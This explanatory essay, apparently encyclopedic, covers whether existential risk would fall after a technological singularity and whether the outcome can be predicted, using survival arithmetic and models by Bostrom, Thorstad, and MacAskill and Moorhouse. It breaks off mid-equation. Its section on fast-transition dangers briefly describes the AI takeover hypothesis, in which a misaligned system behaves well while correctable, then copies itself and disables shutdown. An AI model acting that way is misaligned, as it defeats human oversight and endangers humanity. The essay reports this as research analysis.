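# Existential risk after a technological singularity, and whether its outcomes can be predicted

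## The two claims and the terms they use

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which machine or enhanced intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and quickly transforms civilisation. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported John von Neumann as saying that technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would soon far exceed human intelligence. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Ulam and Good and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

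Some people who take this prospect seriously hold that if humanity gets through the singularity, it will be far safer than it is now and will stay that way. This is the safety claim. Others hold that nobody living before the singularity can foresee what follows it, and that earlier technological change was not unpredictable in this way. This is the event horizon thesis, named after the boundary of a black hole, because light from inside that boundary cannot reach an outside observer.

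The researcher Carl Shulman made a plain version of the safety claim in a 2022 comment, which is reproduced in the EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Shulman thought it "quite likely" that the rate of existential catastrophe would fall towards zero within a few centuries "if civilization survives". Only two of his seven grounds mention AI, and the others include wealth, cheap detection of pathogens and settlements in space. His claim is therefore about the effects of advanced technology in general over centuries. In the singularity version, the risk falls in a much shorter time, and it is often also claimed that the transition would bring humanity under one supreme decision-making agency, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton.

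The "if" in Shulman's sentence limits the safety claim to futures in which a singularity does not kill everyone. Someone can therefore accept the claim and still think that a singularity will probably kill everyone.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Some of the disagreement about prediction is about what "singularity" means. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) divided views of the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and a more ambitious "strong claim".

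The accelerating change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the observation that advances in technology speed up further advances. People who expect the next fifty years to bring roughly as much change as the last fifty will therefore expect too little. In its strong form, the view holds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict dates. LessWrong's summary of the schools gives Kurzweil's date for the singularity as 2045.

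Such forecasts can look solid. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years and some capability needs a thousand times more than is available today. A thousand is about ten doublings, so the capability arrives in about twenty years. If the forecaster was wrong about the requirement by a factor of ten, the date moves by less than seven years. This method gives a date for reaching a threshold, but it is much less useful for predicting how dangerous life will be afterward, since nobody has a data series for existential risk after a singularity.

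The intelligence explosion school, in which Yudkowsky places Good and himself, focuses on a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that improves intelligence. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Whether the process keeps growing depends on whether that average, *k*, is above or below one. With *k* = 0.9, a single improvement leads to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten improvements in all, and then the process stops. With *k* = 1.1, the sum has no limit, and the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred improvements. Physical limits would eventually stop the growth, as Yudkowsky acknowledges.

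This school casts doubt on forecasts that assume human researchers will keep setting the pace, but it also makes the bold forecast that intelligence will rise quickly and end in minds far beyond human ones. The chain reaction gives no basis for predicting what those minds would do with the world.

The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind, and much weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after the creation of a superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, because to know what such an intelligence would do, you would have to be at least as intelligent as it is, just as you would have to play chess as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

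Yudkowsky points out that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because it means trying to outguess a superhuman mind, and the strong intelligence explosion claim, because progress should speed up once minds run at the speed of transistors.

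People still confuse the meanings in ordinary use. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Fortune (2025) took this to mean that AI had begun to improve itself, so it read the event horizon school's term as a description of an intelligence explosion. Altman also predicted that AI would contribute to the world in many ways, but someone who had reached an event horizon in Vinge's strong sense would have no basis for that prediction.

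The definition at the head of this section covers only what happens to intelligence and to civilisation. It rightly leaves open whether anyone could foresee the result, because making unpredictability part of what "singularity" means would settle that question by definition.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The safety claim also needs an account of what humanity would be safe from. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the standard definition of an existential risk as a risk that intelligent life originating on Earth will be wiped out, or that its potential will be permanently and drastically reduced. A temporary reduction does not qualify. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as a horrible but "endurable" disaster, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

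In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) divided existential risks into four classes based on technological maturity, which he defines as levels of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
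| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks further technology |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair | Machines without consciousness replace people |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity in good order, then loses its prospects | Hostile extraterrestrials destroy civilisation |

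Only one of the four categories is extinction, though ruination can also lead to it. A permanent tyranny belongs under stagnation if it stops technological progress, and under flawed realisation if it masters technology but misuses it. Bostrom suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and chemical manipulation of the brain could make such a regime impossible to overthrow.

Suppose a singularity leaves ten billion people under a government that nobody can ever remove and that allows them nothing worth having. The government is so competent that the chance of extinction in any century is one in a billion. On Bostrom's definition, an existential catastrophe has already happened, even though extinction is less likely than at any earlier time in history. Risk per century is the probability that an existential catastrophe happens in a given century if none has happened before, so it no longer applies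 to this world. "If humanity survives" therefore has to mean "if no existential catastrophe occurs", which is a stricter condition than people being alive. Showing that the world after a singularity would be stable also doesn't show that it would be safe, unless the stable condition is shown to be a good one.

Bostrom's definition uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the biological species. If people gradually changed themselves into something else, or gave way to descendants of another kind, that need not be a catastrophe, and he thinks a permanent bar on any such change might be one. Whether the change is a catastrophe depends largely on what the successors are like. A rich civilisation of machines with no inner experience would be a flawed realisation, since arguably nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom accepts that these judgements are partly about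 values, so two people could agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

Permanence is hard to observe. After ten years, a tyranny that will fall the next year may look just like one that will last a million years, so calling it an existential catastrophe means predicting that it will not end. Extinction is much easier to recognise. Someone who denied that anything could be predicted after a singularity would therefore have trouble saying how likely most existential catastrophes are, or even whether one had occurred.

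### The time of perils

The safety claim's pattern of danger now and safety later has a well-known source outside the literature on AI. In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) imagined a history that might repeat itself on many planets. Life evolves, intelligence appears, and science gives intelligent beings the power to save and to take lives on an enormous scale. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and get safely through what Sagan calls "the time of perils", while others perish.

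Sagan thought the Earth was in a critical period. For the first time, the same technology allowed a species to wipe itself out or travel to other worlds. He thought this period would last a few centuries. The chance that a random moment in the planet's 4.5 billion years would fall within it is less than one in ten million.

He used this to answer an argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who reasoned that people alive today are probably not at a special point in the history of the species. Gott calculated from the age of humanity, without considering any particular danger, that it would last at least another 12 years and at most another 8 million, each with 97.5 per cent confidence. Sagan replied that the present is special, because the short-term prospects are worse than Gott's method implies, and the long-term prospects are better for a species that survives the short term.

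The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now and will later be low, so it needs an estimate for each period. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century were fairly typical, but that they rest heavily on subjective judgement. If the true figure is much lower, there is no time of perils and the safety claim loses most of its interest.

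Sagan's way out of the time of perils was restraint and self-sufficient settlements on other worlds, not a singularity. A person can believe in a time of perils without expecting superintelligence. Someone who does expect superintelligence may still think that dangers will keep coming after it.

He also admitted how little he could foresee. "No one can say how it will turn out down here," he wrote, and later he asked how he could dare to guess about humans in the far future. He still argued that the beings who reach the stars will be more farseeing and more prudent than people are now, because a species that gained power without wisdom would have destroyed itself first. This reasoning is better than it may look, because it requires no knowledge of future technology, only the premise that survivors must have whatever traits survival required. But it is weak support for lasting safety. Traits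 that got a species past nuclear weapons may be no use against later threats, and the argument gives no reason to think survival is likely.

### Why the claims conflict

Stated as a probability, the safety claim is that risk per century will be low after the singularity, given that no existential catastrophe has happened by then. This implies that most of the bad things that could happen later are unlikely. The strong event horizon claim is that nobody before the singularity is in a position to call any later course of events likely or unlikely. Someone who accepts it cannot predict that humanity will be safe or that it is doomed, since both are forecasts. Vinge wrote of an "opaque wall across the future" and also that the era beyond it could be "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility. These statements are consistent, because a person can name possible outcomes without saying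 which will happen.

This does not make safety and doom quite equivalent, because ignorance is itself a reason for caution. In Bostrom's example, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave, the cave is unsafe for the purpose of deciding whether to go in, even if it is empty. Somebody who thinks the future after a singularity cannot be predicted may reasonably call it risky in this sense, but not safe.

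The conflict is weaker if the event horizon thesis is only that the details will be strange. A person who knows almost nothing about a distant civilisation can still have grounds for confidence about one feature of it. Some of Shulman's reasons are of this kind. An asteroid that hits one planet will not hit a colony on another, whoever lives there and whatever they want. But the more a case for safety depends on conduct rather than physics, the more the event horizon thesis weakens it. Shulman also expects AI police systems to enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. That depends on what very capable minds will choose to do, which Vinge thought no human could know.

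The safety claim also requires more foresight the lower the later risk is supposed to be. That the risk will be lower than today's is a modest prediction, but that civilisation will last millions of years is a much stronger one, because even a 1 per cent risk per century would more likely than not end civilisation within ten thousand years.

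## How risk per century determines long-run survival

A civilisation that lasts a thousand years has to get through ten centuries one after another. Let *r*₁ be the risk in the first of them, *r*₂ the risk in the second if the first went well, and so on. The chance of getting through *n* centuries is then

*P*ₙ = (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₙ)

If the risk is 20 per cent in one century and 10 per cent in the next, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. Each *r* is the risk for a civilisation that has survived so far, so the formula holds even if the centuries are not independent.

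If the risk *r* is the same in every century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. As with radioactive decay, the time it takes for this chance to fall to one half is the half-life.

| Constant risk per century | Half-life in centuries | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Chance of surviving a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 1 in 5 billion | practically nil |
| 1% | 69 | 37% | practically nil |
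| 0.1% | 693 | 90% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 99% | 37% |

A civilisation that faced an existential risk of 0.1 per cent every century would almost certainly not last a million years, even though the risk to anyone alive today would be small. A million years is not especially long for a species, since typical ones last between one and ten million.

A risk also looks smaller when it is stated per year rather than per century. In an EA Forum discussion, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, one participant calculates that a risk of one in ten thousand a year leaves about a 99 per cent chance of surviving each century. That risk therefore belongs in the 1 per cent row of the table, with a half-life of about seven thousand years.

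The philosopher David Thorstad used the same arithmetic in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) to criticize an argument by Bostrom. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ lives in total. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad objects that this is a reduction in cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in those ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, a constant risk per century would have to be below about two in a million. (Thorstad writes 1.6 in a million, though his formula gives 1.8.) For an even chance, it would have to be about one in 14 million.

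### Why the risk has to keep falling

Any constant risk, however small, makes eventual catastrophe certain. A civilisation has a chance of lasting for ever only if the risk shrinks towards zero fast enough. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, studied this problem for anything that can survive or perish, from a species to the data on a hard drive. He calls a sequence of yearly survival chances "survivable" if their product over infinitely many years is above zero.

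If the risk *r* is below 100 per cent in every century, a civilisation has some chance of lasting for ever exactly when the sum *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + … is finite. For any *r*, 1 − *r* is at most e^(−*r*), so the chance of surviving *n* centuries is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first *n* risks. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero. If the sum is finite, the risks after some century add up to less than one half. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be greater than the sum of the separate chances, so a civilisation that reaches that century has at least an even chance of lasting for ever. It has some chance of getting there, because it has only a finite number of centuries to get through first and some chance of surviving each of them.

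If existential risk starts at 20 per cent per century and halves every century, the risks add up to 0.4, and the chance of surviving for ever is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 65 per cent. Most of the danger comes early. The chance of surviving the first five centuries is about 66 per cent, and all later centuries together lower it by less than one percentage point. Eubanks measures the total danger as the number of periods at the initial risk that would be as dangerous as the entire future, which here is about 1.9 centuries.

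If the risk in each century is 20 per cent divided by the century's number, it is 20 per cent in the first century, 10 in the second, 6.7 in the third and 5 in the fourth. This risk also falls towards zero, but the sum 0.2 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …) grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually, though it may take a long time. The chance of survival is 54 per cent after ten centuries, 34 per cent after a hundred, 14 per cent after a million years and about 3 per cent after a billion.

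The two examples have identical risks in the first two centuries, and in the third they differ by less than two percentage points. Even perfect data from the first two centuries couldn't show which civilisation had a 65 per cent chance of lasting for ever and which had no chance. A forecast of lasting safety therefore depends mostly on risk in the distant future, and even impressive early progress is poor evidence about that.

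The risk doesn't have to fall every century. But if it keeps returning to 1 per cent forever, however rarely, the risks add up to infinity and the civilisation is certain to die out eventually. That can take a very long time. If the risk reaches 1 per cent only in century 10, century 100, century 1,000 and so on, this happens just seven times in a billion years, and the chance of surviving all seven is 93 per cent. The safety claim doesn't require humanity to last forever. For a finite period, the useful test is the sum of the risks in that period. If they add up to 0.1, the chance of survival is at least 90 per cent. A risk that is low but not falling can pass this test for ten thousand years and fail it badly for a billion.

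Eubanks also gives an example of how a survivable sequence could arise. Someone stores data on a hard drive that has a 50 per cent chance of failing each year. Every year they add another drive in a separate place and rebuild any that failed. The chance of losing everything therefore halves each year, from 50 per cent in the first year to 25 in the second and 12.5 in the third. The data have a 28.9 per cent chance of lasting for ever, even though no drive is more reliable than the first.

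Copying protects the data only if the drives fail independently. Eubanks supposes that there is also a constant yearly chance of an event, such as a giant comet strike, that destroys all the copies at once. This is a common-cause failure, and extra copies can't reduce the risk below the chance of that event. If the comet has a one in ten thousand chance of arriving each year, the half-life of the data is less than seven thousand years, however many drives there are. Something that can't copy itself lacks even the protection of copies, and Eubanks argues that it can survive only by getting better and better at predicting its surroundings.

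### Risks that last and risks met once

The product formula treats every century alike, but dangers differ in how they build up over time. Bostrom distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as the condition that causes it. For example, the cumulative chance of an asteroid collision grows with every year that people live on Earth without a defence. A transition risk occurs once, during the passage from one condition to another. It adds a single factor to the product, so a civilisation that survives a transition with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe doesn't face that risk again.

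Estimates of risk per century can hide this difference. Suppose some transition carries a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, has a 10 per cent chance of happening in each century until it does, and is the only danger humanity faces. The risk in the first century is 5 per cent, and humanity has an even chance of lasting for ever. Someone who took the 5 per cent for a permanent state risk would give humanity a half-life of about 14 centuries and no chance of lasting for ever. The risk per century for those who survive falls to 2.8 per cent by the tenth century and to 0.06 per cent by the fiftieth, even if nobody becomes wiser or better defended, because the survivors are increasingly likely to have already been through the transition.

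The singularity version of the safety claim depends on the danger being mainly a transition risk. The main worry is that people will get the creation of superintelligence wrong, and they have to create it for the first time only once. But the danger may not end with the transition. The invention of nuclear weapons was also a transition, and it created a state risk that still exists. Transitions can also keep coming. If every century brought a new technology with a 1 per cent chance of destroying everyone, the series would be as deadly as a permanent risk of 1 per cent per century. So the safety claim holds only if a singularity leaves little state risk behind and few transitions of comparable danger follow it.

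### Three histories of risk

Suppose that existential risk this century is 20 per cent. This could fit into at least three different histories.

| History | Risk in earlier centuries | Risk now | Risk later | Chance of surviving the next 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always risky | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 in 5 billion |
| Step up to permanent danger | 0.01% | 20% | 20% | 1 in 5 billion |
| Time of perils | 0.01% | 20% | 0.01% after two centuries | 63% |

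Humanity's long survival is strong evidence that life was not always this risky. *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 3,000 centuries. If the risk had been even 1 per cent in each of them, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in 12 trillion. However, anyone around to do this calculation will find that humanity has survived, whatever the odds were. But the record also seems to contain few near misses before the twentieth century, and a species that had survived for 3,000 centuries through extreme luck would probably have had many.

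Choosing between a step up and a time of perils is much harder, because both have the same past and present. Thorstad thinks that people who believe the current risk is high have some reason to expect a step up. They usually blame new technologies with unprecedented destructive power, and future technologies will probably be more powerful still. But in more familiar cases, a very high risk of death rarely lasts long. Someone with a dangerous infection soon dies or recovers, and people who recover usually return to near their old level of risk.

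I wouldn't give much weight to this kind of comparison, or to the mere thought that it would be a strange coincidence for risk to rise and then fall.

A patient recovers because the body has an immune system, and the dispute is about whether civilisation has anything that works like one. A fall in risk needs a cause, and explaining that cause is the only way to distinguish the two histories.

### Thorstad's model of the time of perils

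Many longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, believe that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Thorstad (2023) tests this belief with a model in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a simpler model, which he credits in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century has the same value *v* if humanity survives it, that the risk *r* of existential catastrophe is the same in every century, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. The last assumption leaves out permanent tyrannies and other ruined futures in which people survive.

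The expected value of the future in this simple model is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20 per cent, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1 per cent it is worth 999. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave all later risks alone, the gain is *fv*, whatever *r* is. When *r* is higher, there is more risk to remove this century but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century, whether it falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1.

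Thorstad tries several ways of raising this figure while keeping the risk at 20 per cent. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, counting this one as the first, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of the number, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Even a 90 per cent cut in the risk of every century from now on is worth only 45 centuries, because civilisation still ends fairly soon at a risk of 2 per cent per century. He concludes that a time of perils is the most promising way to combine a high risk now with an enormous expected future.

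In that version of the model, humanity faces *N* perilous centuries at risk *r*, followed by a constant later risk *r*ₗ. The expected value of the future is

*V* = *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] × (1 − *r*)/*r* + *v* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ × (1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ

The first term covers the perilous centuries. The second is the chance of getting through them, multiplied by the value of the safer future beyond. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction *f* then adds

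*fv* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fv* × *r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × (1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ

The part before the plus sign cannot exceed the value of one century, so any astronomical value must come from the part after it. Thorstad's table gives the value, in centuries, of a 10 per cent relative cut in this century's risk, from 20 per cent to 18 per cent.

| Later risk per century | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
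|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160.0 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

For two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999, which comes to 16 centuries. Thorstad's prose gives 160 centuries for this case in both the 2022 working paper and the penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward*. This is a slip, since his formula and his table both give 16. The 160 is the result for a later risk of 0.01 per cent.

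Thorstad concludes from the model that the perilous period must be short and the later risk must be very low. To show why the period must be short, he compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance on every day of a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first person has a 64 per cent chance of surviving and should spend a lot on staying alive. The second is almost certain to die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time that remains.

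The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes the hypothesis as less than 50 centuries of elevated risk, followed by a risk of less than 1 per cent per century. These limits are far too loose to guarantee that the 10 per cent cut has great value. With 20 perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, both well within the limits, the cut is worth less than half a century. With 50 perilous centuries, the later risk would have to be about one in 45 million for the cut to be worth 16 centuries, and humanity would have only one chance in 70,000 of surviving to reach that safer period.

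These are conditions for astronomical value, and the safety claim could be true without the first, a short perilous period. A long perilous period makes it unlikely that anyone will reach safety, but those who did would still be safe. A singularity that arrived soon and was over quickly would also keep the perilous period short almost by definition. What remains to be shown is that the later risk would be low enough. Thorstad finds growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space too weak as reasons to expect a large enough fall in risk. However, he explicitly sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity, so he leaves the singularity version of the claim largely untested.

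His model is also pessimistic because it assumes that risk drops once and then stays constant, so every future in it eventually ends in catastrophe. If the later risk kept falling quickly enough for its sum to be finite, some futures would never end, and the expected number of centuries would be infinite. The EA Forum participant who did the yearly risk calculation would like to see a time of perils model with decaying risk, but admits to having no strong intuitions about how risk will behave over the coming millennia. Nobody has shown that the convenient assumption of a constant *r*ₗ is correct.

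### Whether a small chance is enough

Some people accept Thorstad's arithmetic but think he is asking the wrong question. In their view, if no arrangement of society would hold the risk very low, the future will be fairly short whatever anyone does. If some arrangement would, what matters is whether humanity has any chance, even a small one, of reaching it before a catastrophe. They doubt that anyone could be confident that no such arrangement exists, and they point to error-correcting codes, which let computers keep data intact on unreliable hardware.

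The model's results support their argument. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in this century and the next, then one in a million per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, adds about 16,000 centuries to expected survival. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that the later risk will be that low, and it otherwise stays at 20 per cent for ever, the cut still adds about 160 centuries, nearly all of them from the unlikely case.

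One objection is that this is all-or-nothing thinking, since society might well settle into a risk of 1 per cent per century, somewhat as it has lived with nuclear weapons. Defenders of the reply can agree, because such a future would be long by today's standards but still tiny compared with the ones they have in mind. A stronger objection is that the 1 per cent chance of the good case needs its own argument. The good case requires the risk to fall by a factor of 200,000 and never rise again for long, and showing that this would be very valuable doesn't establish how probable it is.

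The reply also supports the safety claim less than it may seem to. A 1 per cent chance of reaching lasting safety might justify a great deal of effort, but anyone who thinks the chance is that small even after humanity survives a singularity believes that the survivors will probably not be safe.

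## Why danger might peak during the transition

Existential risk would peak during a singularity only if the transition created temporary dangers. People who expect a peak usually point to the creation of the first superintelligence, which humanity might get wrong, and to new weapons that arrive before defenses against them. They add that governments would have to respond to both at the speed of human institutions. Much of this argument depends on technology changing far faster than it does now.

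### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten.

Their argument starts with the growth of research effort. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. A given level of AI ability gets about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the hardware available for running AI systems grows about 2.5 times a year. They multiply these two trends to conclude that there could be 25 times as many AI researchers each year. This growth matters little while AI does little research. But if AI and human researchers each contributed one unit of effort, the total a year later would be about 26 units, and human growth would account for only 0.04 units of the increase.

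This growth will run into limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs can grow about another 10,000 times before power supplies and other constraints stop them. In their conservative scenario, training runs have already stopped growing when AI matches human researchers, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times in a decade. (One passage gives ten billion for this scenario, but their table and their calculation use ten million.)

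Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and duplicate more of one another's work as their numbers grow. Using economists' estimates of both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that progress at ten times the normal pace for a decade would take about 600 times the present research effort. Research effort in the conservative scenario is far greater than that, enough for over 300 years of progress.

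The weakest step in the argument involves experiments, since thinking faster does not shorten a drug trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments and replace some of them with simulations, and that fields such as mathematics could advance quickly regardless. However, they also describe a more pessimistic model, in which extra researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that can only happen one after another. In that model, ten million times the research effort raises yearly productivity growth from 1.5 per cent to 19.6 per cent. That is only a little above the 15 per cent needed for a century of progress in a decade, and it does not account for discoveries becoming harder to make. They concede that the case is no longer clear once this is included. The size of the speed-up therefore depends less on the number of AI researchers than on how much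 research can proceed without waiting for experiments.

Their data end in March 2025, and one of their trends has since become steeper. They cited METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which had found that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. METR measures that length by how long the tasks take skilled people. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR later lowered its estimates of task length for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and in May 2026 it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. This is good evidence that AI is improving faster, but weak evidence that the wider acceleration has begun, because the tests do not measure how quickly new technologies come into use or how much of AI's improvement is due to AI.

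### Dangers of a fast transition

MacAskill and Moorhouse list ten "grand challenges" that such a decade would bring: AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power, lock-in of values, the treatment of AI agents and digital minds, the division of resources in space, new competitive pressures, damage to public reasoning, the use of sudden abundance, and challenges nobody has foreseen. They include a challenge if decisions about it could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth, so many failures would be much less severe than an existential catastrophe. But they think the yearly risk of global catastrophe would rise significantly for many years.

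The best-known danger is AI takeover. An AI system whose goals conflict with human interests might behave well while people can still correct it, then seize power once it has copied itself and disabled the means of shutting it down. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers cited by MacAskill and Moorhouse, just over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that a failure to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a careless developer is likely to win a race to superintelligence, because a careful one must also solve the problem of making it safe. Controlled fusion has similarly proved harder than uncontrolled fusion, as engineers made hydrogen bombs in the 1950s but still have no fusion power stations.

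The same paper treats this as a transition risk. An aligned superintelligence would not be a threat, and it would be powerful enough to remove other threats. But this assumes that the first success ends the danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some people to misalign advanced AI on purpose, as the makers of ChaosGPT tried to do shortly after the release of GPT-4. If people can keep building superintelligences, each attempt could end in disaster. The danger passes only if the first aligned systems can prevent or withstand later misaligned ones.

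New weapons could make the transition more dangerous even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one beetle-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar, so someone might build such a force quickly and in secret. An economy a thousand times larger could make a thousand times as many nuclear warheads. New defences can also be dangerous. A country with a reliable missile shield could attack without fearing retaliation, and a rival that expected this might attack before the shield was ready.

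Biology shows why the order of inventions matters. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, imagines a philanthropist whose grant speeds up science, including a discovery that lets individuals engineer deadly viruses. If defences come from AI research that the grant does not speed up, it lengthens the period in which attackers have the weapon and nobody has protection. Clancy also cites research suggesting that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been laboratory skill, more than access to materials. AI that teaches those skills would make the weapons easier to develop.

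Clancy uses forecasts from a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, debated existential risks. The median estimates for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years were as follows.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

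Clancy takes both specialists and superforecasters to foresee something like a time of perils. The specialists' answers imply a peak in risk of about 0.36 per cent a year between 2030 and 2050, followed by 0.05 per cent a year after that. The superforecasters' answers imply little change, from 0.06 to 0.05 per cent a year. The specialists' peak may partly result from people not raising their estimates enough when a question covers a longer period. Their answers about pathogens that nobody engineered also imply a fall, from about 0.2 to 0.07 per cent a year, and it is much less obvious why natural pandemics should be most likely in the 2030s and 2040s.

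Slow institutions are the other source of danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks". The faster pace would matter because human thinking and official calendars would not speed up with it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because the rules required 15 days' public notice.

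Total risk can stay the same even when the risk per year rises. Suppose the next century of technology contains ten inventions, each with a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity. The total risk is a little under 10 per cent whether the inventions come over a hundred years or over ten. Squeezing them into a decade creates a peak by raising the yearly risk tenfold, but the total rises only if haste makes each invention more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they are not arguing that fast progress would be worse than slow progress. Their point about institutions is still a reason to think haste would add danger, since people would have less time to understand each invention before the next arrived.

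### Power without wisdom

None of this explains why risk would fall afterward. Sagan argued that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that the danger will pass if wisdom catches up. The philosopher Toby Ord developed this explanation in *The Precipice* (2020).

Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how greater wisdom would cut existential risk by orders of magnitude. This gap is serious because the argument needs risk to fall from 20 per cent a century to 0.01 per cent, a factor of 2,000. A wiser world would plausibly have fewer wars and better safety rules, but it is much harder to see how these would reduce risk by that much.

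The difficulty is greater if technology gives small groups the means of mass destruction. Suppose a million people could each end civilisation, and each has a one in a million chance of doing so in a given century. The total risk is about 63 per cent. Reducing it to 0.01 per cent would require an average chance of one in ten billion. Wisdom in governments or in most of the population would not be enough, because the risk comes from the least wise people who have the means. Wisdom could help indirectly, by leading societies to keep the means from such people, but anyone who argues that wisdom would reduce the risk this way has to show that the controls would work.

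AI might provide part of the missing explanation. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect its effect on human reasoning to be positive overall, and they suggest that AI negotiators could examine both sides' secrets, agree on a deal and then forget everything else. That would remove one real obstacle to treaties, but it is still far from a factor of 2,000.

### Whether richer societies would buy safety

An economic argument for a peak does not need people to become wiser. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assumes that they are impatient and care only about themselves. His equation for the yearly risk of existential catastrophe at time *t* is

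*δ*ₜ = *δ̄* × *C*ₜ^*ε* × *H*ₜ^(−*β*)

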